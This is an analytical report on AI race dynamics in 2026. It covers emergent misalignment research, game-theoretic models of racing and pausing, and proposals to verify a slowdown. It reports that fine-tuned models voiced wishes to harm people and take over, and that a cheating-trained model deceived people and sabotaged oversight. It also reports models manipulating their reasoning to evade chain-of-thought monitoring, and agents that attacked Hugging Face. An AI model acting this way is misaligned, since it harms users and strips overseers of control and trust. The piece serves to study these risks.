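Some evidence suggests that training a system to do harm creates a further difficulty. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe the data as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, with answers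 that contained security flaws the users had not asked for.

Betley and colleagues then asked the model about unrelated matters. It sometimes gave malicious advice or expressed a wish to harm people and take over the world. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected afterwards for their interesting results. The better estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions registered in advance.

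*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as teaching material, so flawed code alone did not cause it. The original examples seem to have had this effect because they showed an assistant harming a user who trusted it.

### How far the effect spreads

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model, trained only to give wrong advice about cars, first suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so fine-tuning was not merely undoing that training. It appeared in reinforcement learning too, where the model was given no examples of bad answers, only higher scores for producing them.

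Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the models something more like a character than a single bad habit.

A general change of that kind may also be easier to learn. *Follow the Gradient* cites 2026 research which found that the general solution is more stable and fits the training data better than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the general change by varying the learning schedule for one narrow task. They found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

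Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic. They fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with versions fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models became broadly misaligned in both runs. They asked one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

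The broader misalignment also came late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, when its other behaviour had not yet measurably changed. Misalignment appeared in seven runs altogether, and in five of them the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because stopping early usually reduces task performance a little.

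Both consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) also notes that the original effect was much weaker in small models than in GPT-4o. If that pattern continues, the most capable systems will be the most prone to the effect.

### Would a harmful system stay loyal?

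These results suggest that a developer who trains a system to harm outsiders may get one that would harm its developer too. This is plausible but weakly supported, because the experiments measured how models answered questions, not whether they stayed loyal to whoever had trained them. The closest evidence comes from a different test, in which Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It did not become broadly misaligned, but it deceived people more and sabotaged oversight more. A malicious developer would rely on that oversight. A well-meaning developer that accidentally rewards cheating could get the same result.

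A competent malicious developer could probably reduce emergent misalignment by stopping training early or by presenting the harm as justified. Training on insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment when the data gave a good reason for the code. A regime that taught its system that the victims were dangerous enemies might get a system that was cruel to them but otherwise dutiful. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a related method, inoculation prompting, which changes the training data to suppress the unwanted behaviour. In one model it cut emergent misalignment from about 20% to 3%, although targeted prompts could still bring much of it back.

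The developer might also get some warning. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of themselves changed along with their behaviour, so a misaligned model tended to describe itself as harmful. Further training made the models much less harmful, though still more harmful than they were originally. But a more capable system with plans of its own would have good reason not to describe itself honestly.

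### Whether careful developers should try to win

The case for leading has one version for companies and another for countries. Amodei (2026) makes the case for companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that if careful people stay out, the world either goes without the benefits of AI or gets AI from authoritarian powers. Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals start to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

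Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a "healthy lead" to get safety right, for example by doing more alignment work while AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He thought the country could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

They reply that this assumes the US government would want to use its lead to improve safety, and that China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms. They also warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Bauschard (2026) makes a more basic objection in *The Race to What?*, arguing that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh a country's industry, energy and alliances, there is no clear reason to assume the leading country would still control it.

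The size of the lead matters too. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of a less careful rival and needs twelve months of safety work before it can trust its system. It can do a third of that work before the rival reaches the same stage. Then it must either go ahead with the rest undone or let the rival finish eight months before it does.

A four-month lead would be enough for twelve months of safety work if the developer could do eight months of it in advance. Some research can be done early, but nobody can test how a system behaves until it exists. The developer may also expect the work to take four months and discover only partway through that it takes twelve. If it gained its lead by putting off six months of safety work, four months is too short to catch up.

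A larger lead would help, and Amodei wants the United States to have one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his claim that restrictions on China could significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. The Chinese newspaper also quotes Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who calls this "hostile" and finds it contradictory because Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation.

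That reaction matters even if Amodei is right about China. In the 2013 race model with public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, up to the maximum. If restrictions doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader's safety level would stay the same.

### When several developers finish

A careful winner of the race protects people only from its own system unless it also stops others from building theirs. Suppose five developers each build a superintelligence, and each system has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even though each system is 95% likely to be safe.

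The same arithmetic shows what a careful company adds by joining a race that is already under way.

| Developers | Chance that at least one causes a disaster |
|---|---|
| Four, at 5% each | 18.5% |
| The same four, and a careful fifth at 1% | 19.4% |
| The fifth's example lowers the others' risk to 4% each | 15.9% |
| The fifth's arrival hurries the others, raising their risk to 6% each | 22.7% |

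Even a careful newcomer adds some risk, say 1%, so it can make the world safer only by changing what the other four developers do. Lowering each one's risk from 5% to just under 4.8% would be enough to offset the newcomer's own. But a small amount of extra haste would do as much harm. Amodei's race to the top therefore depends on whether Anthropic has made its rivals more careful or has mainly given them another strong competitor, and both have probably happened to some extent.

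The assumption that developers fail independently is doubtful, because they use similar methods and may all make the same mistake. If their failures are correlated, it is less likely that *at least one* fails and more likely that several fail together.

By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought that building AI carefully was enough. He wrote that developers must also increase models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

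### Where good intentions help

A well-meaning developer can use its lead to finish its tests and can refuse to release a system that fails them. It can also be open about what goes wrong. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have looked for its own incidents and might have gone on running the same faulty tests.

Outsiders can't observe intentions, however, and insiders disagree about them. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, accusing both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. One resignation doesn't settle the matter, but Coxon had worked on training models at both companies. Two of the companies with the strongest public commitments to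 safety also had some of the worst containment failures of 2026, so stated intentions are a poor substitute for checking what a developer does.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring qualified outsiders to test powerful models for loss of control, among other dangers, and letting the government block a model that fails. He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Outside tests would make safety depend less on whether a developer is sincere.

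### Better control and the danger of misuse

If people keep control of a superintelligence, the intentions of whoever controls it become extremely important. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this as a trade-off. A misaligned system might take power from everyone, but an aligned one does what its operators want, and they might want to take power from everyone else.

Some of this risk would remain however decent the original developer was. A government could force the developer's staff to change the system, or a thief could copy it. The methods that make a system safe would also work for them:

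- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards those. The people doing the comparing could as easily prefer obedience to a dictator.
- In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity that goes with a quality such as honesty and strengthen it. They could also weaken it.

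Developers can train a system to refuse harmful orders, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 resisted some requests even from its own designers. But a small amount of further fine-tuning can remove such refusals. Wang and colleagues found that the reverse is equally easy, since fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples realigned a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can therefore weaken or restore its alignment.

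A developer could try to make a system's good aims permanent, so that nobody could later turn it to bad ends. But then nobody could correct the aims if the developer had got them slightly wrong. Safety researchers often want the opposite property, corrigibility, which means that a system lets people change its aims or switch it off. Corrigibility makes a system safer while its developer is still finding mistakes, but more dangerous once the wrong person controls it.

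Better alignment can reduce the total risk even if it makes misuse more likely. Suppose the chance of losing control is 30%, and the chance of catastrophic misuse if people keep control is 20%. The overall chance of misuse is then 14%, and the total risk is 44%. If better alignment cuts the chance of losing control to 10%, the overall chance of misuse rises to 18%, because people are more likely to have a system that obeys them, but the total risk falls to 28%. Better alignment would increase the total risk only if it also raised the chance of misuse when people keep control from 20% to above about 38%.

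Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off can be avoided in principle, because developers could align a system with the interests of everyone it might affect, leaving nobody for it to be used against. They admit that their practical argument covers only a few current methods and is partly speculative. They are more hopeful about measures that reduce both dangers at once, such as easing the pressure to race, requiring outside risk assessments and making developers liable for harm. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge because it lets independent researchers study the model and prevents a few companies from monopolising it, but also lets anyone remove its safeguards.

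The possible outcomes differ as follows:

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-meaning developer** | The system does what the developer wants. The result depends on the developer's judgement, and on who gives the orders later. | The system pursues aims that nobody chose, and the developer's good intentions no longer affect what it does. |
| **Malicious developer** | The developer can use the system to dominate or harm others. More reliable control makes this worse. | The system pursues aims that nobody chose, and the developer is in as much danger as everyone else. |

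## Whether a race can be slowed by those in it

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all argued in 2026 that AI development would have to slow down, but they kept building more capable models. Some critics doubt their sincerity, but a developer can sincerely believe that a race is dangerous and still do better by staying in it, as a simple two-player game shows.

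### When holding back pays

Suppose two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. If both race, neither gains a lead and both take less care, so each gets 2. These numbers are invented, and changing them slightly would move the thresholds below.

Racing can also end in loss of control, which leaves both developers with nothing. Call the probability of that p, and assume it is the same whether one developer races or both do. Whenever anyone races, both payoffs therefore shrink to 1 − p times their original size. One developer's payoffs are:

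| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3 | 1 × (1 − p) |
| **Developer races** | 4 × (1 − p) | 2 × (1 − p) |

If the rival races, it is better to race too whenever p is below 1. The rival's system could still cause a disaster even if the developer held back. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 4(1 − p) is more than 3, which means p is below 1/4.

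When p is below 1/4, each developer therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. At p = 10%, they both race and get 1.8 each, although they would each get 3 if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

When p is above 1/4, the game becomes what game theorists call an assurance game. At p = 40%, a developer gets only 2.4 by racing against a rival that holds back, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But a developer that expects its rival to race still gets more by racing (1.2) than by holding back (0.6). Two developers that would both prefer to stop can therefore keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop.

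The amount of trust they need depends on the danger. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q + (1 − p)(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth (1 − p)(2 + 2q). Holding back is better when

q > (1 − p)/(3p)

| Chance that racing ends in loss of control | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 30% | 78% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
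| 75% | 11% |

On these numbers, a developer that sees a 30% chance of disaster should keep racing unless it is at least 78% sure that its rival will stop. That confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If a developer is 90% sure that each of four rivals will stop, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 66% sure that all four will.

The developers may also disagree about p. A developer that thinks p is 10% will race whatever happens. If the other thinks p is 50% but knows what its rival believes, it will race too, because racing brings it 1 instead of 0.5.

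The assumption that one racer is as dangerous as two is pessimistic. If both are racing at p = 60%, each gets 0.8, so a developer would gain by dropping out if that cut the danger below 20%. This is conceivable with only two developers, but with half a dozen, one departure would probably change very little. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, wrote that many safety researchers think their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). If they stop, less conscientious people take their place.

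Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the companies' position its usual label, a prisoner's dilemma. That label is accurate only if the danger is moderate. Developers who think the danger is very high are in an assurance game, in which each would slow down if it were confident the others would too. A government could help them a good deal just by letting each see what the others are doing.

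### The argument applied to states

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They begin with the case for racing made by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. For the sake of argument, they assume that this is true and that governments understand it. They then argue that a government that believes this should fear racing.

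The first danger is war. If superintelligence could cancel out nuclear weapons, China would see an American project to build it as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or China thought it could win the race. Katzke and Futerman object that the case for racing assumes China does understand the stakes, that a project this large probably can't stay secret, and that the United States would have a real chance of losing if China had a real chance of winning.

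The second danger is loss of control. A lead in AI would be militarily decisive only if the leader's AI improved very fast, because otherwise other countries could keep up. But people are also most likely to lose control of AI when it improves that fast. The third danger is that whoever commanded a superintelligence would have enormous power at home as well as abroad, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

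Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and their argument doesn't depend on it being very likely. If each of the three dangers had an independent 10% chance of wiping out everything a country hoped to gain, the combined chance would be about 27%, just above the threshold in the two-player game.

Of the three dangers, the danger to democracy is the weakest reason for *both* countries to hold back. Leaders of an authoritarian state may see more power at home as a benefit, and so may some officials in a democracy. China's government could then be in a prisoner's dilemma while the American public is in an assurance game, and trust alone would not be enough for an agreement.

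The argument also applies only to people who expect AI to give a decisive military advantage. A government that expects AI to spread gradually through the economy has ordinary commercial reasons to compete. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, and distinguish competing for a general technological lead from racing to superintelligence. In 2026, outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart, because companies use the same data centres and much the same models for both.

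Rendall and colleagues come to a similar conclusion. They argue that a race would raise the danger of war by speeding up the automation of warfare and leaving less time for decisions in a crisis. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each government could overestimate its own strength and both could go to war expecting to win. Their discussion of war draws partly on *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of them, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

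### The case for racing, and whether China is in the race

Supporters of racing can accept the game and still argue that the rival has already chosen to race. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, argued in August that a regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which he expected to reject similar limits. If he is right about China, only the column of the table where the rival races is relevant, and racing is always better there.

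Anthropic makes a more qualified case. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial lead in computing power. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the US Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, was the most important factor the United States could control in whether China caught up. This approach is attractive because a country with more chips can slow down a little without losing its lead. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls while asking China to cooperate on safety.

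Another argument for speed is defence, which Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives as the strongest reason he sees for training much smarter models quickly. Other people's AI systems will attack computer networks and perhaps help design pathogens, and defenders will need better systems to stop them. He warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. The argument also works only if the defensive systems are aligned, and he doesn't think any company can yet guarantee that while developing at full speed.

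Both sides are more confident about China than the evidence supports. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", while Sacks predicts how China would respond to American rules. Both could be right, since a government with no plan to build superintelligence may still refuse to follow limits set by another country.

Axios notes that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones. That shows strong competition in AI, but it is poor evidence of a race for a decisive advantage. A government convinced that the first superintelligence would dominate the world would have good reason to stop its companies from giving away their best models.

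China has clearer evidence that America is racing. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei himself, in a 2024 essay, called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who has read that essay might reasonably wonder whether Amodei would use the extra time from a slowdown to pursue that superiority.

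### What insiders asked for in 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the proposed pause as conditional on leading developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together and each being able to verify that the others had stopped. The analysis also discusses the company's "AI safety narrative" as long-term positioning, so at least some Chinese readers are wary of the proposal.

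In July the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" and delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan is unusual in naming a date. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that companies in several countries would keep increasing their models' capabilities, but slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, wants the companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

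*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July, asked for much less. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for slowing AI development, which it said the world lacked, but it did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

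Pachocki went further on 6 September, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards. Yet his account of OpenAI's own strategy matched the two-player game. The company was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier, even though he said explicitly that greatly accelerating research was not necessarily the right choice for everyone collectively.

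Amodei published his own proposal on 12 September, days after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6–12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

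He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and act on their own, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He argued that an extra year or two could therefore greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

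### How others responded

ABC News reported that Altman quickly committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives push companies to be reckless, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspected a commercial motive, because spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not appeal to customers or investors.

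A slowdown that keeps everyone's position in the race benefits the leader more than its rivals, which gives the rivals a reason to refuse. But if the danger is real, a slowdown would reduce it even if the leader proposed it out of self-interest, provided that outsiders can check that the leader is slowing down too.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because competitors that agree to develop products more slowly may violate it. Amodei therefore asked the US government for waivers. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down already amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the conversations developers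 need in an assurance game, where each will slow down only if it trusts the others to do so.

The US government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

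None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei signed it and called it "a start", and Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility. An outside auditor could still be useful if a later agreement limited pace, since somebody would have to check compliance.

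### What has happened since

By late October, Anthropic had not slowed down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR reviewed about 11 weeks of the company's internal data, starting in mid-August, and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI was a large part of the reason. Amodei published his essay proposing a slowdown in the middle of this period, so the estimate shows how fast the company was moving at the time but is weak evidence about whether he meant the proposal.

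Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

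A six-week delay is a real sacrifice when, as Amodei writes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is small compared with the acceleration. A company that worked at twice last year's speed for 46 weeks and did nothing for the other six would still make nearly 1.8 times last year's progress. Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of work, because it delayed only the pretraining of one model.

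The 14-day wait slows development only a little for now but, like any review of fixed length, would slow it proportionally more as generations got shorter. It lengthens a 12-month generation by about 4% and a one-month generation by nearly half.

OpenAI's record is similarly mixed. It held back some training runs in August, but Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher reached a record high in the middle of that month. In September Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, the company was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Delaying the public sale may relieve pressure from the stock market, but it doesn't slow research.

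Developers and governments have taken a few small steps. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei credits the White House with progress towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit AI development, but it might stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other. The US government can also delay a release at short notice. It suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks in the summer, and Nolan reports that it forced OpenAI to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders kept models from customers, but an order of this kind does not stop a developer from using a model to build the next one.

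In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law that would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but objects to the strategy behind it. He argues that Anthropic's example may encourage its rivals to be safer but its success also encourages them to go faster, and that the company could set the same example from second place.

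### What an agreement would have to verify

Verification can help even when the danger is too small to make developers hold back. Suppose that when a developer breaks an agreement, inspectors have a probability d of catching it early enough for its rival to start racing too. The cheat can then expect (4 − 2d)(1 − p) instead of 4(1 − p). With p at 10%, cheating becomes worse than keeping the agreement once d is above one third. With no danger, it becomes worse once d is above one half. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every violation, but they need to catch enough of them in time. If a new generation of AI takes one month, an inspector who visits every three months could discover a violation three generations late.

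| What inspectors would check | Evidence they could use | Whether they can check it now |
|---|---|---|
| The size and timing of training runs | Chips, electricity use and computing records | Yes, inside a company that admits them; only roughly from outside |
| Whether a developer waits before using a new model for research | Records of who or what has used the model | Yes, inside a company that admits them |
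| How fast capabilities are improving | Internal data and interviews | Approximately, as METR did at Anthropic |
| Whether another country has a secret project | Chip sales, large construction sites and intelligence | Uncertain |
| Whether a model is safe enough to continue | Tests, written reasoning and internal activity | Not reliably |

Embedded evaluators make the first three checks possible. Anthropic's plan gives them desks, access badges and company laptops, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators still depend on the company's cooperation. The companies supply METR's access and computing credits, and a company that disliked the findings could withdraw both unless the law required it to provide them.

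In an agreement between countries, chips are the most promising thing to count, since training an advanced model takes thousands of them in large buildings that use a lot of power. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such an agreement because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI and to have little connection with the wider economy. Agreements on other technologies have tended to succeed under those conditions. If superintelligence instead emerges from the commercial models companies already train, satellite pictures of a data centre will not show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

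Inspectors would have to look inside to tell the difference, and what they saw could help a rival catch up or attack. Kokotajlo's rule of sharing everything except the weights would protect the models themselves but give away the methods for building them. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept that readily. They might accept narrower checks, such as sealed records of how much computing power each training run used, if both sides trusted the recording equipment.

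The last check in the table matters most for loss of control, and it would be difficult even if both governments cooperated fully. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, because its models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning out. An inspector can confirm that a company waited 14 days before putting a new model to work, but nobody can yet confirm that the model is safe after the wait.
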